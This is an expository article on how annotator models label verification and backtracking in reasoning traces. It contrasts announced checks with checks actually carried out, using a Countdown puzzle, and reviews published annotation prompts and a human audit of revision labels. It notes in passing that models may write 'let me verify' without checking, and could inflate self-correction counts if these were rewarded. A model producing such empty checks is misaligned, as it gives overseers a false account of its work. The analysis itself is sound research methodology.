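# Stated versus enacted checking in automated labels of reasoning traces

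## What it means to announce a check and to carry it out

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes while it works on a task, including any tool calls and their results. Traces often run to thousands of words, so researchers who study them use a second language model, the annotator model, to read them. They give it an annotation guideline with written definitions and examples of behaviors such as verification (checking a result) and backtracking (giving up an approach that fails). Researchers use the labels or counts it returns to describe how models reason and how training changes them.

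A model can write "let me verify this" and then verify nothing. If the annotator model labels that passage as verification, the label matches the wording but not what the model did. A model can also recheck its arithmetic without saying that it is doing so.

### One puzzle, four endings

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used it to study why some models improve with training and others stall. One of their puzzles is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

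Suppose a model has just proposed an expression. Here are four ways the trace might go on:

- **Version A.** After the correct expression the model writes: "Let me verify. Yes, correct."
- **Version B.** After the correct expression it writes: "Let me verify. 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32. The target is 32."
- **Version C.** The same as B without the opening words: "30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32. The target is 32."
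- **Version D.** The model has proposed (30 + 25 − 3) × 4, which is 208, and it writes: "Let me verify. Yes, correct."

A stated check is a passage in which the model writes that it is checking, has checked or will check. An enacted check is checking work that is visible in the trace, whether a recomputation, a comparison with a condition, a test or an alternative attempt. An unannounced check is an enacted check that the model does not introduce as checking.

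| | Enacted | Not enacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | Version B | Versions A and D |
| **Not stated** | Version C, an unannounced check | The model gives the expression and moves on |

An annotator model can mislabel Version A or D as verification, though each only announces a check. It can also fail to label Version C as verification, though Version C carries out a check without announcing it.

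Grading the final answer will not catch either error. Versions A and D contain the same "check", word for word, but one follows a right answer and the other a wrong one. If the model in Version D had done the arithmetic, it would have written 55, 52 and 208, and the mismatch with 32 would have been plain. "Not enacted" also describes only the text. The network may have evaluated the expression internally before it wrote "Yes, correct", but readers can't tell from the trace.

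A model can also announce that it is backtracking without doing so. Suppose it calculates that (30 + 25 − 3) × 4 = 208 and writes "let me try another method". It has changed its approach if it next tries (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, but not if it repeats (30 + 25 − 3) × 4. The announcement is identical in both cases, so a labeler has to compare the expressions before and after it.

### Why researchers started to count

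Interest in counting came from a training method. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training shifts it toward whatever earned a reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The reward depended on a correct final answer and on following a format that separated the reasoning from the answer. It did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

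The traces also came to contain what looked like self-checking, which no one had asked for. Guo and colleagues reported an "aha moment" marked by a sudden increase in the word "wait". In their printed example, the model interrupts an algebra solution with "Wait, wait. Wait." and writes that it will reevaluate step by step. It then squares both sides of the original equation, as it did at the start of its first attempt, and the excerpt ends soon afterwards. The excerpt shows a stated change of course, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the model enacted one.

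If training on answers alone teaches a model to check itself, then checking should become more frequent as training goes on. The fuller version of the same report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a count of reflective words in an appendix. Three experts each thought of such words and merged them into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, however, the team doubled the maximum response length, and Guo and colleagues report that response length jumped at that point. Any count per response goes up when responses get longer, so some of the late rise may be due to length.

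Other groups built their own word lists. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025) tracked 15 words, including "yet". *SRPO* (2025) sorted its words into groups for rechecking, hesitation and exploring, with "but" and "maybe" under hesitation. It reported that self-reflection, correction and backtracking gradually increased. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 17 terms and marked a whole response as self-reflective if it contained any of them. "Wait" made up about 97.2% of the detections in the outputs it examined.

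The method is still in use. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counts "but", "however" and "oh" as reflection triggers, and *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts a response as reflective if it contains even one phrase such as "let me check".

A word list that includes "verify" flags Countdown versions A, B and D, but not C. It makes both labeling errors, and no choice of words would fix this, because A and B open with the same words.

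### Why language models took over the counting

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) first tried to fix the keyword method by limiting the list to terms that strongly suggest reflection. It left out "wait" and "try again" because they produced too many false alarms. Some false alarms remained. In one response, the model laid out a procedure for finding a multiple of 23 and wrote that one should increase *k* and "check again". This matched the list, but the phrase only described a step in a loop.

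The stronger argument for annotator models is that they can in principle recognize behavior that keyword lists miss, as in Version C. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten base models, which had no instruction training. For one of them, DeepSeek-Math-7B, they compared two ways of tracking reflection. The share of responses with keywords stayed low and nearly flat, while the share with behaviors that GPT-4o identified, using definitions adapted from Gandhi and colleagues, rose clearly. The researchers read the labeled passages and found that many contained none of the keywords.

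Two of their examples are weaker than the argument they support. They present one trace as verification and backtracking without any listed keyword, but the printed trace contains "Let's try again", and "try again" is on their list. They describe the other, a geometry problem about the angle between two lines, as implicit verification because they say the model recalculates the dot product and the magnitudes. In the printed trace, the model calculates each of these once, on the way to the answer, and doesn't compare them with anything. This is ordinary calculation, which belongs in the bottom right cell of the table. So the gap between the two curves may come partly from unannounced checks that the keywords missed and partly from calculation that GPT-4o labeled as checking, though two examples can't show how much comes from each.

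Researchers disagree about where calculation ends and checking begins. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also used an annotator model, GPT-4o-mini, and reports one of its self-reflection labels as a false positive. The problem asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. The model being labeled tried 496, noted that it is not a multiple of 3, moved to 492 and found that it divides evenly. The paper sees no self-reflection here, but the model did test a candidate against a condition and discard it. Gandhi and colleagues describe a model doing something very similar when it tries one Countdown solution after another until one fits, and they call this implicit solution checking. A guideline that treats the terms "self-reflection" and "verification" as interchangeable will be open to the same disagreement.

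To reduce such errors, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* combined the two detectors, using keywords to filter out the annotator model's false positives. But this combination again misses a response like Version C, which has no keyword. *ReflCtrl* (2025) also combines the methods, but in another order. It labels steps by phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" and then validates the labels with a language-model judge. If the judge relies on the same phrases, its agreement would not show that any check took place.

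Replacing a list with a model does not remove the preference for announcements either, because the guideline can reintroduce it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) prompts a classifier to label a step as reflective only if the step explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises it. Steps that mainly perform calculations do not count. Under that rule, "Let me verify. Yes, correct" could reasonably count as reflective, while the bare arithmetic of Version C probably would not.

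### Whether the check made a difference

A model can enact a check without using it. A step is causally used if altering it changes the model's answer or its confidence in that answer. For example, we could change the last line of Version B to "8 × 4 = 34. The target is 32." If the model then looks for another expression, it was using the check. If it still gives (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, its answer did not depend on the check. Finding out requires an experiment, because labels of stated or enacted checking don't show whether the model used the check.

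The "Let's try again" trace in *SimpleRL-Zoo* shows how much announcing a check can differ from carrying it out. The model has already derived the correct value, 27, for an unknown *a*. It then tests whether two of the integers in the problem average 42, but picks the wrong integers, gets 23, and writes that the average is not 42. It tries another wrong pair, gets 27, and gives 27 as its answer, unchanged despite the negative test.

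### Measuring how often labels go wrong

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well an annotator model matches a human reader. Sensitivity is the share of enacted checks that the model labels as checks. Specificity is the share of passages without an enacted check that it leaves unlabeled. Specificity falls when the model labels an announcement that no check follows, and sensitivity falls when it misses a check that was carried out but not announced.

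Suppose a careful reader goes through 20 passages and finds enacted checks in 10. Eight of these are announced, like Version B, and two are unannounced, like Version C. The other 10 passages are four empty announcements, like Version A, and six stretches of plain calculation. An annotator model that relies only on wording will label the eight announced checks and the four empty announcements as checks. It therefore labels 8 of the 10 enacted checks, for a sensitivity of 0.8, and correctly leaves 6 of the other 10 passages unlabeled, for a specificity of 0.6.

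Cohen's kappa puts agreement into a single figure and corrects it for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two labelers agree on 14 of the 20 passages, or 0.7. The annotator model labels 60% of the passages "check" and the human labels 50%, so by chance both labels would be "check" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the passages and "no check" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Chance agreement is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

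If only one of the 10 passages without a check were an empty announcement and the other nine were plain calculation, the same annotator model would have a specificity of 0.9 and a kappa of 0.7, even though it would still get every empty announcement wrong. A respectable kappa is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids this error, unless the sample contains enough empty announcements to reveal it.

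Sensitivity and specificity can also be calculated for words that announce a check, such as "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave a model the opening steps of a solution, either all correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. For a version of the open model OLMo-3 at the end of reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 73.7% of the openings with an error and 25.4% of the correct ones. As a signal of an error, the word therefore has a sensitivity of 73.7% and a specificity of 74.6%. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 47.1% and 80.1%. So "wait" does give some information about errors, but how much depends on the stage of training. The test did not measure whether the model went on to find the error.

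### What a wrong label distorts

Claims that training taught a model to check itself are the most vulnerable to these errors. Suppose that before training, 10 of 100 traces end like Version A and 10 like Version B, and that after training, 40 of 100 end like A and 10 like B. An annotator model that goes by wording would label 20% of traces as verification before training and 50% after, even though the share with an enacted check stayed at 10%.

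A count of phrases can also miss checks that a model carries out without announcing them. Gandhi and colleagues observed that their Qwen model at first wrote out its evaluations, such as that 8 × 35 is 280 and too high, but later in training tried solutions in sequence without any words of judgment. A phrase count would record this change as a loss of checking. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found substantially fewer reflection keywords in a model after reinforcement learning than in its base model, but a keyword count cannot show whether the model checked less or only stopped announcing its checks.

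This problem can also affect explanations of why training works. Under the same training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy on Countdown, while a Llama model of similar size reached about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to behaviors that Qwen showed from the start, especially verification and backtracking, and their evidence includes labels from GPT-4o-mini. If such labels depend on phrasing, part of the measured difference in behavior between two models could be a difference in wording.

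Even a correct count of "wait" has to be compared with a count from earlier in training. Kou and colleagues traced the word through the training history of OLMo-3 and found that it appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens (word pieces) after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. The model therefore already used the word before reinforcement learning, which then multiplied its frequency. They also examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs on base models that lacked the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. This undercuts the use of "wait" as a sign of what reinforcement learning teaches. It leaves open whether those models checked their work, since a model that always wrote like Version C would also have a count of zero.

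Annotator models can get the direction of a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from before reinforcement learning and some from after, without knowing which were which. The weighted share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9% after reinforcement learning according to the panel's labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to those of the main language-model judge, whose kappa with the panel was 0.64. The judge's errors were mostly in sentences from before reinforcement learning, which it labeled as revisions when the experts did not. A second judge, with a kappa of 0.71, got the direction right. The sample is small, and the ​experts agreed on labels by discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have differed on their own.

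## What annotation prompts count as verification and backtracking

If an annotation guideline lets an announcement count as a check, an annotator model that follows it perfectly will label Version A as verification. Only experiments can show whether annotator models follow their guidelines, but the written rules are easier to examine because several research groups have published their prompts word for word.

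The rules differ mainly in what a passage has to contain before it counts. Five demands recur:

- a phrase that announces checking, such as "let me verify"
- a quotation, which the annotator copies from the trace to support its label
- an object, meaning an earlier result that the model is checking, and sometimes the condition that the result has to meet
- new computation, such as redoing a sum or substituting a value
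- a result, which tells the reader how the check came out

Most prompts combine two or three of these.

### Definitions with phrases attached

Later projects, including *SimpleRL-Zoo*, adopted Gandhi and colleagues' definitions. These define verification as the systematic checking of intermediate results, as in "Let's verify this result by...", and backtracking as the explicit revision of an approach after the model detects an error, as in "This approach won't work because..." Both examples end before any checking or revision happens, so a reader given only this guidance could reasonably conclude that the opening words are enough to earn the label.

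Gandhi and colleagues then describe the same behaviors more strictly, by their pattern in the text. Verification means comparing an outcome with the criteria for a solution, and backtracking means contradicting earlier steps and replacing them. "Let me verify. Yes, correct" fits the example phrase but not this stricter description, because it doesn't compare the outcome with any criteria.

For the actual counts, GPT-4o-mini received one trace at a time, with a question for each of four behaviors, and had to report how many distinct times each behavior occurred. Each question came with examples. One example of verification in Countdown was "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22", which contains no checking word, so an annotator that followed it should count Version C. But the example shows a check that finds a mismatch, so it gives little guidance on a bare "Yes, correct".

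The stricter description can also miss checks that the model doesn't state. Late in training, Qwen tried one solution after another without judging them in words. In our puzzle, that might look like "(30 + 25 − 3) × 4 = 208, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32". The model moves on from 208 and stops at 32, but it never compares either number with the target in writing, so an annotator looking for written comparisons would find none.

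### The priming experiments and a missing control

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether the behaviors cause improvement or merely accompany it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles for each of five datasets, with instructions to use only certain behaviors. One dataset contained all four behaviors and one contained only backtracking. The other three each paired backtracking with one other behavior: verification, subgoal setting (aiming for an intermediate target first) or backward chaining (working back from the goal). They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 1,000 traces from a dataset, a step they call priming, and then applied reinforcement learning.

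Models primed this way improved substantially. Llama, which had stalled at about 30% accuracy without priming, could match Qwen with it. When the priming data contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two declined.

To check whether the primed models did better only because they wrote more, the researchers made two control datasets, one with an empty chain of thought and one with placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real traces. Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35% with either dataset. Qwen stopped exploring the behaviors after training on empty chains.

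In another variant, the traces kept the same behaviors but every solution was wrong. Models primed on these traces did as well as models primed on correct solutions. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors matter more than the correctness of the answers.

No control contained announcements of checks without the checks themselves. The placeholder dataset removes both, so it shows that length alone is not enough but doesn't show which of the two a model needs. Traces like Version A, which keep the phrases but omit the arithmetic, would test the announcements alone, and traces like Version C would test the checks alone.

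The dataset of wrong solutions can't replace either. A trace can end in a wrong answer after several sound checks that each correctly reject a candidate, or because the model approved 208, as in Version D. Gandhi and colleagues do not report how many traces were of each kind. Their result is good evidence that priming does not depend on correct final answers, but not that the form of a check works as well as its substance, although the phrase "cognitive behaviors" could suggest either.

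Claude's instructions for the backtracking-only dataset forbade verifying answers, but a solver has little reason to abandon (30 + 25 − 3) × 4 unless it has noticed that the result, 208, is not the target, 32. The traces probably contain such comparisons, in which case the experiment did not fully separate backtracking from verification.

A second experiment used labels to select training data. Qwen-2.5-32B labeled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, and verification and backtracking were infrequent. The researchers then built two pretraining sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents with the behaviors and one from documents with little sign of them. The same model rewrote every document as a question, a train of thought and an answer. Llama performed about as well as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set and reinforcement learning, but improved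 little with the second set. However, only the first set's rewriting instructions explicitly required the behaviors to appear in the thoughts. The rewriting may have added phrases, checks or both, so this experiment leaves the same question open.

### Prompts that accept the opening sentence

*Self-Verification Dilemma* prints five prompts, all for GPT-5. The first counts a step as reflective only if it contains explicit language about the model's own reasoning. This requirement strongly affects the labels, partly because the annotator sees only one step at a time, without its neighbors. The research team split each trace into steps at line breaks. The annotator answers True or False and may not explain.

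If the model puts "Let me verify" on one line and the arithmetic on the next, the announcement gets the label under Version B because it contains the required language. The check itself, which is mainly calculation, does not get the label.

Another prompt extracts the sentences in which a recheck begins. It accepts a sentence only if there is an earlier result, the sentence is meant to find out whether that result is right, and it "performs or initiates" a verification action. The word "initiates" allows announcements such as "Let me double-check the arithmetic here," and all the example sentences are of this kind. The prompt excludes "let me" sentences that do not explicitly mention checking. A filtering prompt is then applied to each extracted sentence by itself and keeps it only if it clearly expresses an intention to verify.

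This is reasonable for the project's purpose, which is to catch a recheck as it starts and steer the model past it when similar rechecks have rarely found an error. To do that, the system has to detect when a check starts, whether or not any work follows. It becomes a problem if someone treats a count of such sentences as a count of checks.

### When a reported outcome is enough

The two remaining prompts in *Self-Verification Dilemma* give the annotator some of the surrounding text, so they could require it to look for the checking work, but they focus on the outcome.

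One prompt sorts reflective steps into "successful" and "unsuccessful" repair actions. A successful one finds a real error and replaces the wrong result. An unsuccessful one leaves the result unchanged, either because it was right or because the check missed the error. Every confirmatory check, meaning one that keeps the earlier result, is therefore labeled "unsuccessful". The prompt requires a "genuine" attempt only for the successful kind, and two of its three example sentences for the unsuccessful kind report an outcome without showing any work: "Plugging it back in, it works" and "Double-checking confirms the previous conclusion." Under these rules, Versions A and D get the same label as Version B, and a count of that label doesn't show how many of the checks were empty.

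Version C never reaches the sorting prompt. That prompt lists typical checking words but marks them as non-binding, so the arithmetic in Version C could qualify without them. But only steps that the first prompt has labeled as reflective are sorted, and the first prompt requires the words.

Under the last prompt, the annotator labels a recheck necessary if it led to a correction, unnecessary if it confirmed the result, and inconclusive if the excerpt does not show how the check ended. If a model writes "let me verify" and then turns to something else, the annotator can choose inconclusive, and the team discards the case. This safeguard does not help with Version A, because "Yes, correct" counts as an outcome and the prompt lists "checks out" among its examples of textual evidence. An annotator would label Version A unnecessary, as if a check had taken place and found nothing wrong.

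### Quotations and explanations

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trains models in abductive reasoning, the search for the explanation that best fits a set of observations. It then uses Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to count several behaviors in the traces, including backtracking but not verification. For each instance of backtracking, Gemini must quote the trace verbatim, preferably in 25 words or fewer, and explain what the reasoning model revised. A contrast word such as "however" counts only if it marks an actual correction. This improves on the word lists that count every "but" and "however" as reflection.

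The prompt's examples of what counts include "Hold on, let me re-read the problem", but its definition requires the model to update or abandon a hypothesis and change direction. In this example, the model only announces a pause. An annotator could still quote the sentence, explain that the model stopped to reconsider, and meet the prompt's format requirements.

The same thing would happen if someone adapted the format for verification and used it on Version A. The excerpt would be "Let me verify. Yes, correct." The explanation would be that the model verifies its expression and confirms it. Both fields would be filled even though the trace contains no check, because a quotation is only evidence that the words are present. The length limit doesn't help either, since an announcement fits easily in 25 words, but an abandoned approach and its replacement often don't both fit.

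Quotations let readers later pick out the excerpts that only announce verification or backtracking. The counts that Gandhi and colleagues collected do not allow this, because a count does not identify the passages it came from.

Two other measures in *CEDAR-GRPO* come closer to requiring an actual check. One counts the rival explanations that a model rules out for a specific reason, so a dismissal like "Option B is incorrect" does not count. The other measures how many details of the evidence the chosen explanation accounts for, and the annotator has to quote a passage that shows the connection rather than one that merely repeats the detail. Both rules restrict what the quotation can contain. The counterpart for Countdown would be to require an excerpt containing a calculation or comparison, such as "8 × 4 = 32". An annotator could quote one from versions B and C but not from A or D.

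Salimi and colleagues considered using their backtracking measure as a training reward but rejected it because a model could raise the count with artificial self-corrections. They kept it for analysis. In the model whose traces they examined, instances of backtracking rose from 0.69 to 1.09 per trace after training, and those of ruling out a rival rose from 0.79 to 1.29. The second increase is better evidence that the reasoning changed, because empty dismissals do not count toward it.

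*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a prompt that calls for quoted phrases, but for another purpose. The paper studies verifiers, models that judge solutions written by other models, and the prompt is used to determine whether a verifier works out its own solution or only inspects the one it was given. That distinction is useful because it concerns what kind of work a check consists of. But the threshold for counting as a solution is low. Partial and implicit solutions count, and it is enough for the verifier to reveal what it believes to be true or false about the problem, so a bare verdict might pass.

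Zhou and colleagues' follow-up prompt is stricter, and other guidelines could copy its instruction to ignore the verifier's final verdict entirely. The annotator, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the correct answer and decides whether the verifier's reasoning contains a mistake. Zhou and colleagues recorded a solving mistake only if a solution was found with the first prompt and an error in it with the second. On hard problems, 39.1% of the cases in which the verifier rejected a correct solution contained such a mistake. An annotator of self-checks that ignored verdicts in the same way would have nothing left to assess in Versions A and D after setting aside "Yes, correct".

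### Testing a result that already exists

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) extended the four behaviors of Gandhi and colleagues to eight categories that together cover a whole trace. GPT-5.4 first splits the trace into steps, then gives each step a single label. The steps must rejoin into the exact original text, so that no filler is lost.

The prompt defines verification as checking an already computed result against a known constraint or condition, and describes the model as "testing, not producing". This definition would have excluded the geometry trace in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which contains only ordinary calculation. The definition includes cue words such as "check" and "let's verify". But steps that restate an earlier result or add only filler commentary belong to a separate category, "other", and Version A fits there.

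The last guideline in the prompt requires the annotator to check, after labeling, whether each step's conclusion already appears in an earlier step. If it does, the label changes to "other", even if the step looks like verification. A confirmatory check always ends with the conclusion it started from, so it loses its label. For example, if a model writes that its expression makes 32, then redoes all the arithmetic and gets 32 again, the full recomputation is labeled "other", the same as filler. A check that finds an error keeps its label because its conclusion is new.

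This makes one of the paper's trends hard to interpret. On problems from AIME 2025, the share of steps labeled verification rose from 5.3% before reinforcement learning to 8.1% after it, while the share labeled "other", which Pardinas and colleagues describe as non-productive, fell from 21.4% to 14.2%. If real rechecks made up 6 percentage points of the earlier "other" figure and 2 points of the later one, actual verification would have fallen from 11.3% to 10.1%. These two figures are hypothetical, and the true ones may be close to zero, but the published percentages are compatible with either a rise or a fall in actual verification.

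### Redoing the work of an earlier step

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the most elaborate rule. It represents a trace as a tree whose nodes are partial solutions, and the sequence of moves the model makes between them. A move can be a calculation, a backtrack or a verification. Gemini 2.5 Pro builds the tree first and lists the moves in a second pass.

To record a verification move to an earlier node, the annotator needs clear evidence in the text that the model solved that node's task again. Reusing a formula or result from the node is not enough. This is the strictest written requirement for computation in any of these prompts.

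However, it has a default for text that indicates verification but shows no such rework. The annotator then records a general check, which is one move from the result back to the original problem and another move forward again. The default does not require any visible work, so the annotator records two verification moves for Version A, which indicates verification and shows no rework.

*ReJump* summarizes these labels as a verification rate, the share of all moves that are verification. A direct solution of our puzzle takes three calculation moves, one for each operation, so its verification rate is 0. If the model then adds "Let me verify. Yes, correct" without rechecking any calculation, two of the five moves count as verification and the rate rises to 40%.

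The worked example in the prompt shows a good reason for the default. In it, a model writes that it will verify a distance and then evaluates two lengths with formulas it derived earlier. This is plainly an enacted check, but the strict rule would reject it because the model does not derive the formulas again. The default accepts it, but also allows a comparison of two calculated lengths and a bare "Yes, correct" to be labeled as the same pair of moves.

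### The rules applied to Countdown

The table applies each rule, as written, to the four Countdown endings. It assumes that the model proposed its expression without first calculating its value. The entries are one reader's interpretation of the rules. No annotator model labeled these endings, and one might depart from its instructions.

| Rule | What it mainly demands | A: announced, no work | B: announced, with work | C: work only | D: announced, no work, wrong answer |
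|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, verification | A comparison with the criteria, though the definition is illustrated with a phrase | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| *Self-Verification Dilemma*, reflective step | A phrase | Yes | Yes, for the announcement | No | Yes |
| *Self-Verification Dilemma*, start of a recheck | A phrase and an earlier result | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Self-Verification Dilemma*, outcome | A result | "Unnecessary" | "Unnecessary" | Never reaches this stage | "Unnecessary" |
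| *Apriel-Reasoner*, verification | An earlier result, a condition and a new conclusion | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *ReJump*, verification | Repeated work, or else any indication of checking | Yes, by default | Yes | Unclear | Yes, by default |
| *CEDAR-GRPO*, backtracking | A quotation and an explanation | No | No | No | No |
| *Variation in Verification*, solving | A quoted claim about the problem | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

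Version C is marked unclear under *ReJump* because nothing in it indicates verification, and the first evaluation of an expression could just as well be a calculation. *CEDAR-GRPO* has "No" throughout because the model never changes direction in these endings. The last row is marked unclear because the rule concerns solving, and an annotator could say that Version B works through the problem or that it only inspects a candidate.

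Columns A and D are the same in every row, so none of these rules would reveal that one of the approvals is false.

Most of the five demands do not, on their own, separate enacted checks from empty ones. Requiring a phrase admits A and D but excludes C. Requiring a quotation excludes none of the four endings, since each contains text that can be quoted. Requiring a result does not exclude empty checks, because "Yes, correct" is a result. Requiring an object excludes Version A, which does not name what it is checking, but a slightly longer announcement would still pass: "Let me verify that (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Yes, correct." This names both the expression and the condition without evaluating the expression.

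Requiring new computation is the only criterion that includes B and C and excludes A and D. The computation can still be wrong. For example, a model might write "52 × 4 = 32, which matches the target" and approve the expression in Version D. That would be an enacted check, but an incorrect one, so a guideline meant to distinguish correct checks from incorrect ones needs a separate label for correctness.

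### Backtracking needs a before and an after

In the earlier example, the model finds that (30 + 25 − 3) × 4 is 208 and writes "let me try another method". It may then change its approach or repeat the old expression. In a third case, it skips the announcement and goes straight from 208 to (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 without comment. The next table applies the backtracking rules to these three cases, again as one reader's interpretation. *Self-Verification Dilemma* has no backtracking label, so the table uses its nearest category, strategy exploration.

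| Rule | Announces a change and makes it | Announces a change and repeats | Changes without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues: explicit revision after an error | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Self-Verification Dilemma*: proposes, compares or shifts approaches | Yes | Yes | No |
| *CEDAR-GRPO*: revises a hypothesis and changes direction | Yes | Probably yes, given its examples | Probably no |
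| *Apriel-Reasoner*: admits failure, then redirects | Yes | No | Probably no |
| *ReJump*: abandons one attempt, then starts a distinct one | Yes | No | Unclear |

The stricter prompts handle backtracking better than verification. *Apriel-Reasoner* defines backtracking as the model acknowledging that something failed and then reversing course. *ReJump* counts a move as backtracking only if the model explicitly abandons one approach and begins a new, distinct attempt. Both definitions require the annotator to look at what the model does after it announces the change.

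*ReJump* also distinguishes new attempts from repeated ones. Its prompt for the Game of 24, a puzzle much like Countdown, requires identical partial solutions to share one node of the tree. A model that announces another method and then repeats its old expression therefore returns to a node it has already visited. The paper separately measures what it calls forgetting, in which a model reaches the same final node twice by calculation. This measure would include traces where the model announces a change but repeats the same solution.

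The last column shows the opposite weakness. All five rules depend on explicit words, such as an admission of error or a statement that the approach has failed. Qwen's late habit of trying one expression after another has no such words, so under most of these rules it would add little or nothing to the counts.

### The case for lenient rules, and for strict ones

Lenient rules take little compute to apply, since an annotator that sees one sentence and returns a single character can label a very large number of traces. Gandhi and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini to balance cost against capability, and a small model can handle a short question with a few examples. By contrast, *Apriel-Reasoner* and *ReJump* both need two passes over each trace, and in the second pass the annotator has to consider all the earlier steps.

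Labels based on wording are likely to be more consistent. Two annotators will usually agree on whether a sentence contains the word "verify", but less often on whether a calculation is new, or on whether a model that tries 496 and then 492 is checking candidates or just looking for the answer. This agreement is useful for comparing many models on the same footing, but it does not show that the label means what its name suggests.

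The best argument for leniency is that a model may check its work without writing out the computation. A person who has written 8 × 4 can see that it makes 32 and may write only "yes, that works". A model may also evaluate the expression internally and write only the verdict, so "Plugging it back in, it works" could be an accurate report of an unwritten substitution. A strict rule that requires visible computation would miss every such check. It would miss more of them on easy problems, where there is less reason to write anything down, and this could skew comparisons between easy and hard problems.

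However, a model can very easily produce phrases. Salimi and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving backtracking out of their reward, and it applies wherever labels feed back into training. If labels are used to choose a model's training traces, a lenient rule may favor traces that contain the phrase, and the next model may announce more checks without carrying out more.

A rule that requires visible computation gives something like a minimum for the true number of checks, provided the annotator applies it correctly. But a phrase rule does not give a maximum, because it leaves out Version C, so the true number need not lie between the two counts.

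The labeling rule should depend on the claim being made. A phrase rule is adequate for studying how often models use the language of checking, or for a system that has to detect when a recheck begins. For the claim that training taught a model to check its work, the rule should require visible computation but not a checking phrase or a new conclusion. None of these prompts contains a clear version of that rule. The text-pattern description from Gandhi and colleagues comes closest because it requires neither a phrase nor a new conclusion, but their example phrases favor labeling by wording, and a written comparison would satisfy the description without a full recomputation.

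## Automated labels compared with human labels

Researchers can check whether annotator models credit the right passages by having people label the same text. Kou and colleagues did this in the audit mentioned earlier, where one of the two annotator models got the trend over training backwards.

### A blind audit of revision labels

Kou and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning changes what OLMo-3 does when it writes "wait". They defined a revision as a sentence that changes an earlier value, negates an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. Their definition is closer to backtracking than to verification, because it excludes checks that only confirm an earlier result.

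The main judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which gave a one-letter answer for each sentence. A script first removed any discourse word from the start of the sentence so that the word could not decide the label. For example, "Wait, is that correct?" would become "is that correct?" The judge was combined with a simple rule that searches for replaced values and explicit negations.

On the full set of traces, revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences over training, while "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. The share of "wait" markers followed by a revision within two sentences also fell, from 51% to 42%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the model learned to announce revisions more often but make fewer of them.

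In an audit of the labels used for these figures, ten annotators with PhD-level training in related fields read 60 sentences, some from the base model and some from step 1,900 of reinforcement learning. "Wait" was most frequent at step 1,900, a late checkpoint but not the final release, where it appeared 17.0 times per 1,000 tokens. The panel discussed each sentence until it agreed on one label, and an author recorded the labels with a tool that suggested no answers. In an earlier version of the audit, an AI agent drafted the labels for the panel to confirm, which could have influenced the panel.

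Kou and colleagues stratified the sample, drawing separately from sentences with and without a revision marker, and with and without a hit from the rule. They then weighted the results to estimate the share of revisions in each model's text. They also ran a second judge, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Labeler | Revisions, base model | Revisions, step 1,900 | Kappa with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
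| Expert panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

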